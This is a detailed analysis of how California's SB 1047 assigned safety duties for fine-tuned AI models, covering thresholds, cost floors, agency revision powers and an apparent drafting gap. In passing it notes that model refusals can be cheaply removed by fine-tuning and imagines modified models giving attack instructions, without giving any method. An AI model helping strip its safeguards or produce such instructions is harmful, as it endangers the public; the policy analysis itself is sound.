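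The Qwen example does not show that such a stranger could cause a catastrophe, because Dolphin's different answers about politics are not evidence that it had become better at designing weapons. Mowshowitz had also accepted in the spring that people could cheaply remove a model's refusals. He thought a company publishing its weights should assume that a malicious user would strip out the safeguards first, and should "find a new plan" if its safety plan depended on refusals. He saw the low cost of fine-tuning as a reason to keep the original developer responsible, while Howard saw it as a reason not to regulate the release of models at all.

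## 20 June 2024: a fixed fine-tuning threshold that an agency could change

On 20 June, a fixed threshold replaced the 25 percent rule, which had lasted about two weeks. Under the new rule, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model, whatever the size of the original. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had set out this rule for its 18 June hearing, in a rewrite of the bill that also redefined "developer" and let a state agency revise the threshold starting in 2027. The committee passed the bill unanimously, according to Tech Policy Press.

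### Two ways to become a covered model

The earlier drafts had defined derivatives very broadly and then, on 5 June, made an exception for heavily retrained ones. The committee started from the covered model instead. A model could be covered because somebody had trained it with more than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million, or because somebody had made it by fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations or more. The new term "covered model derivative" took in four kinds of copy:

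- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that somebody had changed after training by means other than fine-tuning;
- a copy that somebody had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations;
- a copy that somebody had combined with other software.

(A model fine-tuned with exactly 3 × 10^25 operations fell under both definitions, which is unlikely to have troubled anyone.)

The 5 June text had left open whether the original training counted towards the total. The fixed threshold settled this, at least for original models that were already covered, because 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning were enough by themselves.

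The committee's text still did not make clear who was responsible when the original model was slightly too small for the bill to cover. It defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained covered model, so further training of a smaller model did not count, and only the ordinary test of 10^26 operations and $100 million could apply. A company that added 10^27 operations to a small free model would have met that test on its own. But if the original took 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company added 3 × 10^25, the finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, though neither company had performed 10^26. Under the 25 percent rule, the second company would have been the developer because it had added a third of the original compute. Under the new wording, there was a fair argument that the model was covered but had no developer. The committee may not have intended this, because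 its own summary of the rule referred to fine-tuning "an existing model" rather than a covered one.

### A developer was now whoever did enough training

The committee thought the exclusions in the old definition of "developer" created loopholes. It asked whether OpenAI would escape the bill if it bought a computing cluster and used it only to train its next model, since the definition excluded computing clusters. A court might well have ruled that a company that owns a cluster can also be a developer, but the wording gave companies a basis for arguing otherwise.

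The committee's replacement had no exclusions. It defined a developer as anyone who "performs the initial training of a covered model", either by using enough computing power to train a new model or by fine-tuning an existing covered model heavily enough. The wording is slightly odd, because fine-tuning is by definition not initial training, but it meant that fine-tuning on a large enough scale counted as the initial training of a new model. The committee said that it wanted to focus on people who were in a position to comply.

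The fixed threshold was an improvement for most modifiers. A hospital that fine-tuned a covered model on its medical notes no longer needed to work out whether it was an "application developer using sourced models". It had used far less than 3 × 10^25 operations, so it was not a developer and had no duties under the bill. A large company that retrained a covered model with 10^26 operations and built a product on it could no longer claim to be only an application developer.

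The definition also applied to a company that fine-tuned its own model. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations or more created a second covered model, and the company needed a protocol before it started. A smaller update produced a derivative. If the company had already filed a certificate of compliance for the original, it did not have to file another when it released the derivative.

It became less clear who counted as a developer in two cases. The first was a company that bought a finished model from its developer and published the weights. Ownership no longer mattered and the company had not trained anything, so it was arguably not a developer. The second was fine-tuning sold as a service, where the customer supplies the data and pays, while an AI company runs the computation on its own machines. The bill did not specify which of them "performs" the training. At 3 × 10^25 operations, whichever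 one did would have had the full set of duties, and the other would have had none.

### How the fixed number compared with the percentage

The two rules set the same threshold only when the original model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, since a quarter of that is 3 × 10^25. The new rule was more lenient for those modifying smaller models and stricter for those modifying larger ones.

| Operations used to train the original | Threshold under the 25 percent rule | Fixed threshold | Fixed threshold as a share of the original |
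|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 30% |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 25% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 6% |
| 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3% |
| 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^25 | 0.3% |

For example, Company D used 2.6 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model at the bottom of the range, which had been trained with just over 10^26. The 5 June version of the bill had made Company D the developer of a new model, but the 20 June version made its model a derivative again and returned responsibility to Company A, which had trained the original.

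For larger models, the change favoured the original developer. Suppose a company publishes a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations, and a modifier fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^25, or 10 percent as much. Under the percentage rule, the original developer would have had to prevent critical harm from the result, and the modifier could have more than doubled its fine-tuning without becoming responsible. Under the fixed rule, the modifier would already have been responsible. At a price of $100 million per 10^26 operations, the modifier would have spent $50 million on computing power, so the result is hard to call unfair.

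The committee did not explain why it preferred a fixed number or why it chose 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model that only just qualified as covered, that number is close to the old threshold of 25 percent of the original training compute, so the drafters may have rounded the figure for the smallest covered model and applied it to all of them. A fixed number was also more practical, because modifiers could count their own operations without knowing how much compute the original developer had used. The committee therefore deleted the duty to give modifiers enough information to work out the 25 percent, which removed the risk that developers would have to reveal a figure many of them kept secret.

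Modifiers still needed to know whether the original was a covered model, and the bill did not require developers to tell downloaders this. Developers did have to certify their compliance every year to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which had to publish summaries of its findings. A careful modifier could perhaps have learned from those summaries whether the original was covered.

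The case for a percentage is that the same amount of training changes a bigger model less. A larger model generally needs more operations to process each piece of text, so 3 × 10^25 operations retrain it on less text. If the original model had been trained with 10^28 operations, the modifier would have taken over responsibility after adding 0.3 percent to its training, even though nearly everything the model could do came from the original developer. The case for a fixed number is that it reflects what the modifier can afford. A company that can spend $30 million on computing power can also pay for safety tests, however much the original developer spent.

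But that second argument depends on prices. If the cost of computing fell by 90%, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $3 million, and the threshold would apply to much smaller companies. The bill's $100 million condition prevented this for newly trained models, but in June the bill had no such condition for fine-tuning. The drafters added a $10 million condition in August.

### The committee's doubt about its own threshold

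The committee recognised a serious flaw in the threshold. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than initial training, but the original developer was responsible for everything a modifier did using up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the original compute for the smallest covered models. The committee wrote of this duty, "It is not clear that this is possible."

The committee supported the doubt with a rough comparison in tokens, the short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model reads. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, an unconfirmed figure that the committee thought was probably in the right range. OpenAI also told customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. If each example has about 2,048 tokens, 100 examples contain roughly 200,000.

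A set of 200,000 tokens is about one part in 65 million of 13 trillion. Suppose a developer trains a covered model on the same 13 trillion tokens, using 10^26 operations. Each token then takes about 7.7 × 10^12 operations, so one pass through 200,000 tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^18. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, that costs about $1.50. Responsibility moved to the modifier at $30 million, nearly 20 million times as much.

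OpenAI's figure was for the point at which customers could see any change in behaviour, which might only be a new tone or a different format for answers. The comparison therefore does not establish that $1.50 of fine-tuning makes a model dangerous. Teaching a model to help with a weapon it knows little about could take much more. But the committee did not need to prove that small changes were dangerous, because the original developer had to consider every kind of fine-tuning between $1.50 and $30 million before it published the weights, and nobody knew how much of that range was safe.

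The committee overstated the developer's duty when it described it as "guaranteeing the safety" of the model. The bill required only that the safety protocol provide "reasonable assurance" and that the safeguards be reasonable. A developer that tested its model against the kinds of fine-tuning people were likely to attempt, and found no serious danger, could have complied without testing every kind. But it could not release the model if there was still an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause or enable a critical harm.

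The bill used one threshold both to end the original developer's responsibility and to begin the modifier's, so no number could satisfy both. A lower threshold would have helped the original developer only by making more modifiers into developers. If responsibility had moved after 200,000 tokens, the original developer would have had almost no changes to predict, but the hospital would have needed a safety protocol for a job that cost a few dollars at most. At 3 × 10^25 operations, the hospital did not become a developer, but the original developer was responsible for a very wide range of changes.

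Two thresholds might have worked better than one. The original developer's responsibility could have ended at a fairly low level of fine-tuning, and the modifier's duties could have begun at a high one. Nobody would then have had the special duties for models fine-tuned by an amount in between, which is presumably why this option did not appeal to people who wanted somebody to be responsible for every dangerous model.

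### What the agency could change from 2027

The committee's remedy was to let the state revise the thresholds as evidence improved. The committee expected that as researchers learned how much initial training gives a model harmful capabilities, they might also learn how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. The Frontier Model Division would have had to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after, setting both the compute threshold for new models and the threshold for fine-tuning. If it missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

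The committee described the Division's discretion as "considerably constrained". The updated definition had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, and apply to the models posing the greatest risk of enabling critical harms. The Division also had to consider how much compute had gone into models likely to cause such harms, similar thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, industry, government and the open-source community. A five-member Board of Frontier Models would have supervised the Division. The governor would have appointed three members with the Senate's approval, one each from industry, academia and the open-source community, and the legislature's leaders would have chosen the other two.

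These constraints limited the initial threshold more tightly than the fine-tuning threshold. The committee wanted the Division to be able to lower the initial threshold if models trained with 10^25 operations became dangerous, and pointed out that the European Union already used that figure. But the Division could not change the $100 million condition. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, training a model with 10^25 operations costs $10 million, so the bill would not have covered such a model whatever threshold the Division chose. In practice, the Division could have done much more to reduce the number of newly trained models the bill covered than to increase it. It might have wanted to reduce it, since the committee thought that models trained with 10^26 operations could turn out to be harmless and that reviewing them all might overwhelm the Division.

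The fine-tuning threshold had no dollar minimum. As long as the original was a covered model, the Division could have lowered the threshold to 10^24 operations, or about $1 million of computing at the same price, if it could justify the change under the general standards. The committee's assurance that the bill affected only models costing more than $100 million to train was true of the original models, but someone modifying one could spend less than that and still fall under the bill.

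The list of things the Division had to consider did not include research on fine-tuning, even though the committee had justified the power by citing a gap in knowledge about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. The closest item concerned the compute used to train models likely to cause harm. The omission was probably an oversight and not a real obstacle, because the Division could have relied on the general reference to scientific literature.

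A threshold that could change every year would have caused problems for existing models, because the definitions made no exception for them. Suppose a modifier fine-tuned a covered model with 10^25 operations in 2026, producing a derivative, and the Division then lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24. Under a literal reading, the derivative would have become a covered model and the modifier its developer, although it was too late to write a protocol before training. If the Division had raised the threshold, some models would have turned back into derivatives, and their original developers would have become responsible again for versions they had been free to ignore. The bill did not tell the Division to exempt earlier work, though a sensible regulator would have done so.

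The enrolled text kept the power to revise but changed who would exercise it. The Government Operations Agency, the larger state department that was to house the Division, would have issued the regulations itself, and the Board would have had to approve them before they took effect. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained that no agency could alter the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

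### A developer could have copied its own model

The committee also closed a loophole that had been in the bill since February. The definition of a derivative model had included unmodified copies, even if the original developer owned and operated them. Most of the bill's duties applied only to models that were not derivatives, so a company could train a covered model, copy it unchanged to other hardware, and claim that the copy was exempt.

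This would have required no special effort. A company that offers a popular model to the public runs identical copies of it on many machines, so nearly every version that customers use is a copy of the file that came out of training.

The trick might not have worked. Some of the main duties applied before training began, and copying the finished model could not undo them. The duties before release fell on the developer of the "nonderivative version", which was the same company. A judge would have had good reason to reject such an artificial reading. But the bill relied on companies to decide which duties applied to them, and fixing the wording was easier than waiting for a court to resolve the problem.

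The committee fixed this problem by making the developer responsible for both "covered models and covered model derivatives", so a model's status as a derivative no longer excused anyone. For derivatives it controlled, a developer had to provide security and a way to shut them down, and report safety incidents. For derivatives in general, including those on other people's computers, it had to identify tests in its protocol, put reasonable safeguards in place, and make harmful actions traceable as far as reasonably possible. It could not make a model available if the risk from the model or its derivatives was unreasonable.

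That last prohibition covered commercial and public use. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that it did not mention private or not-for-profit use, and said the effect on companies that used models in-house was unclear. A large modifier that retrained a covered model for its own staff could have argued that the prohibition did not apply, though it would still have needed a protocol before it started and an assessment of the model before using it.

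The committee also removed the original developer's duty to write requirements for the makers of derivatives. It abolished the limited duty exemption, and with it the rule that a developer seeking the exemption had to allow for unlimited further training.

Part of that rule came back in another form. The protocol still had to explain how the developer's tests assessed post-training modifications of any size. It also had to address the possibility that someone could use the model to "create another covered model" with hazardous capabilities. Since heavy fine-tuning now produced a covered model, the original developer arguably had to plan for versions above the threshold too, even though the modifier had the main duties for those versions.

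### What changed on 3 July

Foley & Lardner reported that the Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 July. The amended text, published on 3 July, kept the main provisions: the threshold of 3 × 10^25, the definitions of developer, fine-tuning and covered model derivative, and the power to revise the numbers from 2027. Orrick (2024), another law firm, gave the same two routes to becoming a covered model in a summary of 19 July.

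Two nearby additions did affect modified models. The first concerned software that combines several models. In June the privacy committee had removed the test that protected the developer of a safe model when somebody cheaply joined it to an unsafe one. The committee thought the test was too broad. In its example, the developer of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree might escape the bill because the culprit could have used a knife instead. The committee replaced the test with an exclusion only for harms from information that was otherwise publicly accessible, which did not protect the developer of the safe model.

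The 3 July text restored some of the protection. It excluded harms from combined software unless the covered model had materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause them. The developer of a safe model was therefore not responsible if an unsafe model alone provided that ability. But a developer whose safe model had materially contributed could still be responsible, even if any of several other safe models would have served the culprit equally well. Under the 5 June text, that developer would have had a defence.

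The second addition was the rule against shifting liability to customers by contract, including through standard terms that a customer could only accept or refuse. Together with the June changes, it stopped companies from using contracts, the obvious private means, to divide responsibility. A company could still publish its weights under a licence that forbade dangerous modifications, and could perhaps sue a modifier who broke it, but it could not use the licence to make the modifier responsible to the state in its place. The modifier took on that responsibility only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

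## August 2024: a ten-million-dollar minimum for fine-tuners

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 on 15 August with further amendments, published on 19 August. Two of them reduced the number of modifiers who would count as developers. A modifier now had to use more than $10 million worth of computing power, in addition to at least 3 × 10^25 operations. It also had to do all of that fine-tuning itself, so other people's earlier modifications to the model did not count.

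### How the cost floor worked

The drafters based the cost of fine-tuning, like the cost of training a new model, on the average market price of cloud computing when the work began. Even a company with its own data centre or a large supplier discount had to use that price. Spending on staff and data did not count. Because the price was fixed at the start, a company modifying a model could work out in advance how much training it could do before it became a developer.

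Public accounts of the rule often left out the threshold for computing operations, which made the bill sound broader than it was. Fortune (2024), for example, reported Wiener's defence that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. At the bill's implied price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, a company that spent $20 million on fine-tuning would have used only 2 × 10^25 operations, too few to make it a developer.

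The final amendments, on 22 August, seem to have left the minimum unchanged. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* quotes the definition of a covered model as it stood after the committee's changes, and the enrolled text has the same number of operations, dollar figure and method of pricing.

### Why the drafters wanted a figure no agency could change

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, described the minimum in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as further protection for "the open-source ecosystem". Anyone who used less than $10 million of computing power to fine-tune a covered model would have no obligations as a developer, and no government agency could change that. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives the same assurance, apart from a small exception barring contractors from retaliating against whistleblowers.

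The second part of this promise responded to startups and their investors, who feared that an agency able to revise the threshold every year might eventually lower it enough to cover them. With the $10 million minimum in place, lowering the fine-tuning threshold below 10^25 operations would have had no effect, because at the price of computing implied by the bill, fewer operations than that would have cost less than $10 million.

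The minimum also reduced the risk that a lower threshold would cover people who had already finished their work, because the bill would still not have applied to anyone who had used $10 million or less of computing power.

But a permanent minimum also weakened the privacy committee's plan to let the thresholds change with the evidence. If researchers had found that $2 million of fine-tuning could make a safe model dangerous, the agency could not have required the people doing it to test their models. Apart from inflation adjustments, only the legislature could have changed the figure, as with the $100 million condition.

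The $10 million minimum helped people who modified open-weight models more than it helped the companies that published them. Mowshowitz summarised the rule as leaving the original developer, rather than the modifier, responsible for any fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million, although the bill's definition of a derivative did not quite match that summary.

This may be why the amendments did not satisfy some defenders of open-source AI. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August. They acknowledged the improvements but still expected the bill to push developers towards keeping advanced models closed. They also questioned exempting small companies, arguing that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulators to protect their own power. They wanted legislators to look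 for ways for small firms to safely meet the same requirements as large ones.

### Anthropic's version of the floor

The $10 million figure probably came from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if the legislature made a list of changes. One minor change was a new fine-tuning threshold of "$10M or 10% of the cost of the original model, whichever is greater".

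Anthropic argued that a threshold in dollars would be more objective and predictable. It said that fine-tuning another developer's model on that scale was rare, so the change would limit the duties to larger companies with more resources. It did not expect the threshold to fully settle who was at fault, and thought several companies might share the blame.

The drafters adopted Anthropic's $10 million minimum but not its threshold of 10 percent of the original model's cost, and they kept the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. At the bill's implied price, that much computing cost $30 million, so a fine-tuner had to spend that amount to count as a developer, whatever the original model had cost. Anthropic's threshold would have been $10 million for a model that had cost $100 million, $30 million for one that had cost $300 million, and $100 million for one that had cost $1 billion. The bill was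 therefore more lenient than Anthropic's proposal for the smallest covered models and stricter for those that had cost more than $300 million.

In a post on 16 August that Maginative reproduced, Wiener thanked AI developers, startups and academics for their feedback on the bill, rather than crediting Anthropic alone. But Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was behind many of the committee's amendments, and the matching figure suggests that the ten-million-dollar minimum was one of them.

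In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as roughly halfway between its own proposal and the original bill, and judged that the benefits now probably outweighed the costs. It thought the thresholds clearly directed the bill at large developers and largely exempted smaller ones. It did not comment on the missing 10 percent.

### When the floor would have made a difference

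At $100 million for 10^26 operations, reaching the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million. Anyone who reached it had therefore already spent three times the $10 million minimum, so the new condition changed nothing. It would have mattered only if the agency had lowered the threshold below 10^25 operations or, with the threshold unchanged, if the price of computing had fallen by two thirds, to about $33 million for 10^26 operations.

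The price of computing power in 2024 was uncertain. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz cited rough estimates by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older Nvidia chip. On those figures, reaching the fine-tuning threshold would have cost $21 million or $33 million. The price would have had to fall by a little over half from the lower estimate, or about 70 percent from the higher one, before the $10 million minimum mattered.

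The same calculation can be done using the hourly price of renting a chip. Suppose a chip can theoretically perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose the modifier achieves 40 percent of that speed, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Each chip then performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, and 3 × 10^25 operations take about 20.8 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs less than about 48 cents an hour, the total is below $10 million and the floor matters.

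Faster chips raise that figure, because the modifier needs fewer hours. The table assumes 40 percent utilisation throughout, and the rate of $2 an hour is only an illustration.

| Theoretical speed (operations per second) | Chip-hours for 3 × 10^25 operations | Cost at $2 an hour | Hourly price below which the floor matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 20.8 million | $41.7 million | $0.48 |
| 2 × 10^15 | 10.4 million | $20.8 million | $0.96 |
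| 4 × 10^15 | 5.2 million | $10.4 million | $1.92 |

The critical price also depends on utilisation. For the slowest chip in the table, it is 36 cents an hour at 30 percent utilisation and 60 cents at 50 percent. Numerical precision matters as well, because the bill counted every operation equally but chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. A modifier who trained at lower precision would usually have got more operations for each dollar.

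The drafters did not specify which chips or what kind of rental contract should go into the average market price. Clark's two estimates show how much the choice could matter. A modifier whose costs were near the $10 million minimum would have had some freedom to choose assumptions that kept it outside the bill's scope, if a court found them reasonable.

Mowshowitz expected the $10 million minimum to matter soon, because he presumed that 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than that by 1 January 2027, when the agency's own thresholds were to take effect. If so, the agency could have raised the fine-tuning threshold, but lowering it would have had no effect.

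After that point, cheaper computing would have kept increasing the amount of fine-tuning a modifier could do without becoming a developer. If the price of 10^26 operations had fallen to $10 million, that limit would have been 10^26 operations, over three times the original threshold. A newly trained model would have needed more than 10^27 operations to be covered, because of its own $100 million condition. The dollar conditions would have kept the fine-tuning threshold at a tenth of the threshold for a new model. Without the $10 million minimum, it would have dropped to 3 percent.

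### Several people fine-tuning the same model

The other change meant that a modifier had to keep track only of its own fine-tuning. The June drafts had left open whether it also had to add other people's earlier fine-tuning, but the final text defined a developer as "a person" who fine-tuned a covered model or a derivative with enough computing power and at sufficient cost.

Suppose Company A publishes a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, and three unrelated companies, E, F and G, fine-tune it in turn. Each starts from the previous company's version and adds 2 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $20 million. Together they have used 6 × 10^25 operations and spent $60 million, which is twice the operations threshold and six times the floor. But none has reached the operations threshold alone, so none is a developer.

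It is harder to say who is responsible for G's version. The definition of a covered model mentioned the amount of fine-tuning but not who did it. If the three contributions are added together, G's version is a new covered model with no developer. If each contribution counts separately, G's version remains a derivative of A's model, and A's duty to take reasonable care extends to it. The second reading fits the purpose of the bill better because it leaves somebody responsible.

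That reading could be hard on A, which would have remained responsible no matter how many unrelated companies each stayed just below the threshold. A's main protection would have been the separate requirement that its own conduct had caused or "materially enabled" the harm.

The outcome changes if any one of the companies passes the threshold alone. If F adds 4 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $40 million, F becomes the developer of a new covered model, and G's later version is a derivative of F's model. The definition does not require F to know how much E had done.

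The bill was less clear about one company that fine-tunes the same model twice. If E adds 2 × 10^25 operations in the spring and the same number in the autumn, its own total exceeds the threshold, and a court would probably add the two runs together. But the drafters set no period for the count, and they tied the price to "the start of fine-tuning" without providing for a second start.

Suppose that E, F and G agree beforehand to divide one large training run among themselves. The bill defined a "person" to include joint ventures, syndicates and any "group of persons acting in concert", so the three companies would count as one person who had used 6 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $60 million, and that person would be a developer. The group would have needed a safety and security protocol before starting its fine-tuning, but the drafters did not specify how its members should divide the work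 of writing the protocol, testing the model or hiring an auditor.

Calvin instead wrote that "common law legal standards", rules that judges have developed through their decisions, would stop people from coordinating their runs to evade the threshold. The definition of "person" was a firmer safeguard because it was in the bill itself and applied whether or not anyone intended to evade the threshold. For example, universities that shared a run because none could afford it alone would also have been acting in concert.

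The bill also limited a company's ability to avoid liability by splitting the work among its subsidiaries. Courts would have had to ignore corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages.

Open-source projects could fall between these cases. A coordinator might publish a training plan and invite anyone to download the latest version, train it further and upload the result. The contributors would share a goal and expect others to continue their work, but they would sign no agreement and might not know each other's names. The bill did not define "acting in concert", so a court would have had to decide whether they were one person. If it decided they were, someone who contributed a few thousand dollars of computing power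 could have belonged to a group with all the duties of a developer, despite the sponsors' assurance that nobody who spent less than $10 million would have any.

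## Who would have answered for which modified model under the final text

The final text of SB 1047 appears to contain a drafting mistake. Its definition of a derivative left out copies of a covered model fine-tuned for $10 million or less, and nearly all fine-tuning costs less than that. The sponsors plainly meant the original developer to remain responsible for these copies, and other clauses would probably have led a court to a similar result. The bill was also unclear about models that started just below the threshold for a covered model, and it never moved responsibility to people who changed a model without fine-tuning it.

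### The definitions side by side

The enrolled text from the California Legislature largely kept the June definitions. After the August amendments, its two rules for fine-tuned copies of a covered model were:

- The copy was a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.
- The copy was a derivative if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, the cost of which "exceeds ten million dollars".

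The final text set no conditions on size or cost for the other three kinds of derivative: unmodified copies, copies changed in ways "unrelated to fine-tuning", and copies combined with other software.

The mistake is in the cost condition for derivatives. A modifier became a developer only by exceeding both fine-tuning limits, so any fine-tuned copy that stayed within at least one of them should have counted as a derivative. But the definition covered only copies that stayed within the operations limit and exceeded the cost limit.

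| Operations used for fine-tuning | Computing cost | Literal status of the modified model | Who the sponsors thought was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 × 10^25 | More than $10 million | New covered model | Modifier |
| Less than 3 × 10^25 | More than $10 million | Derivative | Original developer |
| Less than 3 × 10^25 | $10 million or less | Neither | Original developer |
| More than 3 × 10^25 | $10 million or less | Neither | Original developer |

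At the bill's implied price, $10 million buys 10^25 operations. A fine-tuned copy therefore met the literal definition of a derivative only if the modifier used between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations and spent between $10 million and $30 million. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its medical notes, or a stranger who spends a few hundred dollars training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, would have produced neither a covered model nor a derivative.

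Cheaper computing would have eliminated even that narrow band. Once 3 × 10^25 operations cost $10 million or less, nobody could exceed the limit on cost without also exceeding the limit on operations, so the clause would not have applied to any fine-tuned copy. Larger fine-tunes would have started to escape too, because a modifier could have passed 3 × 10^25 operations without spending $10 million.

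The mistake seems to have been introduced in August with the $10 million minimum. When Foley & Lardner summarised the bill in July, a fine-tuned derivative was a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The August drafters added the same cost phrase to the definitions of a covered model and of a derivative, probably by copying it from one to the other. The phrase was correct for covered models, which had to exceed both limits. The definition of a derivative needed an "or", so that it included fine-tuning that either stayed within 3 × 10^25 operations or cost no more than $10 million.

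(There is another sign of haste. The bill adjusted the $10 million in the definition of a covered model for inflation every year from 2026, but it had no such rule for the $10 million in the definition of a derivative.)

The state agency could not have corrected this. It could have changed the number of operations starting in 2027, but the wording that would have applied from that year contained the same cost phrase.

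### What the sponsors and the lawyers thought it meant

The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described a derivative as any "copy of or modified version of a covered model", with no condition on cost. In the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin wrote that when a bad actor modifies a safe covered model to make it highly dangerous, the original developer would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the bad actor. He did not suggest that a low modification cost would exempt the developer from liability.

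According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, the original developer would have been responsible for any fine-tune below either limit. The bill would have worked that way if its text had used "or".

Law firms gave their clients several different accounts of the clause. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated it almost word for word, including "exceeds $10 million", without comment. Covington (2024) said that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which is the rule for a new covered model. Pillsbury listed fine-tuned models as derivatives without any limits, while Kilpatrick's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* (2024) mentioned only unmodified copies and copies with changes unrelated to fine-tuning. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), an academic paper, restated the clause accurately but treated every copy of a covered model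 fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative.

None of these commentators pointed out that cheap fine-tunes were missing, so the gap is an interpretation of the bill's wording.

Two of the legal commentaries raised problems with measuring cost. Kilpatrick warned that the exact cost of training might be hard to establish. The Recorder's *Navigating California's SB 1047* (2024), by two lawyers at Winston & Strawn, raised a concern about transparency because developers would assess their own costs. Neither mentioned a further difficulty with derivatives. The definition relied on the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", but somebody who makes a derivative is not a developer. The only developer who could assess the cost was the company that had trained the original, and it would not have seen the modifier's bills.

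### Whether other clauses closed the gap

The original developer could have been responsible for a cheap fine-tune even if it was not a derivative, because the developer still had duties for the model it had released. Suppose Company A publishes a covered model, and a stranger spends $1,000 fine-tuning it to give precise instructions for attacking a power grid. An attacker follows the instructions and causes $600 million in damage.

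The definition of critical harm covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in which "a model" provides precise instructions, and that model did not have to be a covered model or a derivative. But a covered model or derivative had to cause or materially enable the harm. Company A's model arguably materially enabled it, if the stranger could not have produced the dangerous version without that model. The copy the stranger downloaded was also a derivative, because unmodified copies counted as derivatives. The Attorney General would still have had to show that Company A's own conduct in publishing the weights had materially enabled the harm, and that the company had failed to take reasonable care.

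Company A's safety protocol had to cover post-training modifications of any size, so the company could not have claimed that its tests did not need to cover cheap fine-tuning. If it had ignored the $1,000 fine-tune, its protocol would have been deficient, and a court could have considered this when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

These duties close most, but not all, of the gap for a published model. The developer had to take reasonable care to make the actions of its model and that model's derivatives traceable, but read literally, this duty did not cover a version that was neither.

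The gap could have mattered more for a company's own updates. Suppose Company A keeps its model on its own servers and later spends $2 million fine-tuning a new version that replaces the one customers were using. The duties to be able to shut down a model and to report safety incidents applied only to covered models and derivatives, and under a literal reading the update was neither. In June the privacy committee had stopped companies from escaping their duties by copying their own models unchanged, but under the August wording they could arguably escape them by changing the copy slightly.

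A court could have avoided this result in several ways. One was to treat the update as a covered model in its own right, because training it and its predecessor took more than 10^26 operations in total. Company A did that training, so it would be the developer. But this argument applies to every fine-tuned copy of a covered model, so it would make the separate rule for heavy fine-tuning redundant. Courts generally try to avoid reading a law in a way that makes part of it redundant.

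The clause on copies "combined with other software" might also have covered cheap fine-tunes. The bill called a fine-tuned version "a copy of a covered model", which suggests that it was still a copy after fine-tuning. Weights cannot do anything until a program runs them, so one could argue that a cheap fine-tune was combined with other software, and became a derivative, as soon as somebody ran it. But the same argument would cover a version that another company had retrained for $40 million. The original developer would then have been responsible again for exactly the models that the fine-tuning threshold was meant to remove from its responsibility.

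A neater solution is to read "the cost of which" as referring to the 3 × 10^25 operations that form the limit, rather than to the computing power that the modifier actually used. The clause would then cover any fine-tune that did not exceed a combined limit of 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. A $1,000 fine-tune does not exceed that limit. Most people would not read the sentence this way, but this reading gives the result that the sponsors described.

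The bill also instructed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A court that followed this instruction would probably have treated cheap fine-tunes as derivatives, since the legislature had no obvious reason to include a $20 million fine-tune and leave out a $1,000 one. A company facing a penalty of $10 million or more would have argued that the state could not punish it under words the legislature had not passed. That argument would have been somewhat persuasive in a dispute about traceability or a missed incident report, but much less so if the original model had clearly enabled a disaster.

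The flaw in the definition might even have given the original developer a new defence. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models and their derivatives. Read literally, a cheap fine-tune that was neither a covered model nor a derivative counted as another source. A company might have argued that instructions its own model gave were already public because a stranger's modified copy gave them too. A court would surely have rejected this argument, but only by departing from the literal definition.

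### Models that started just below the threshold

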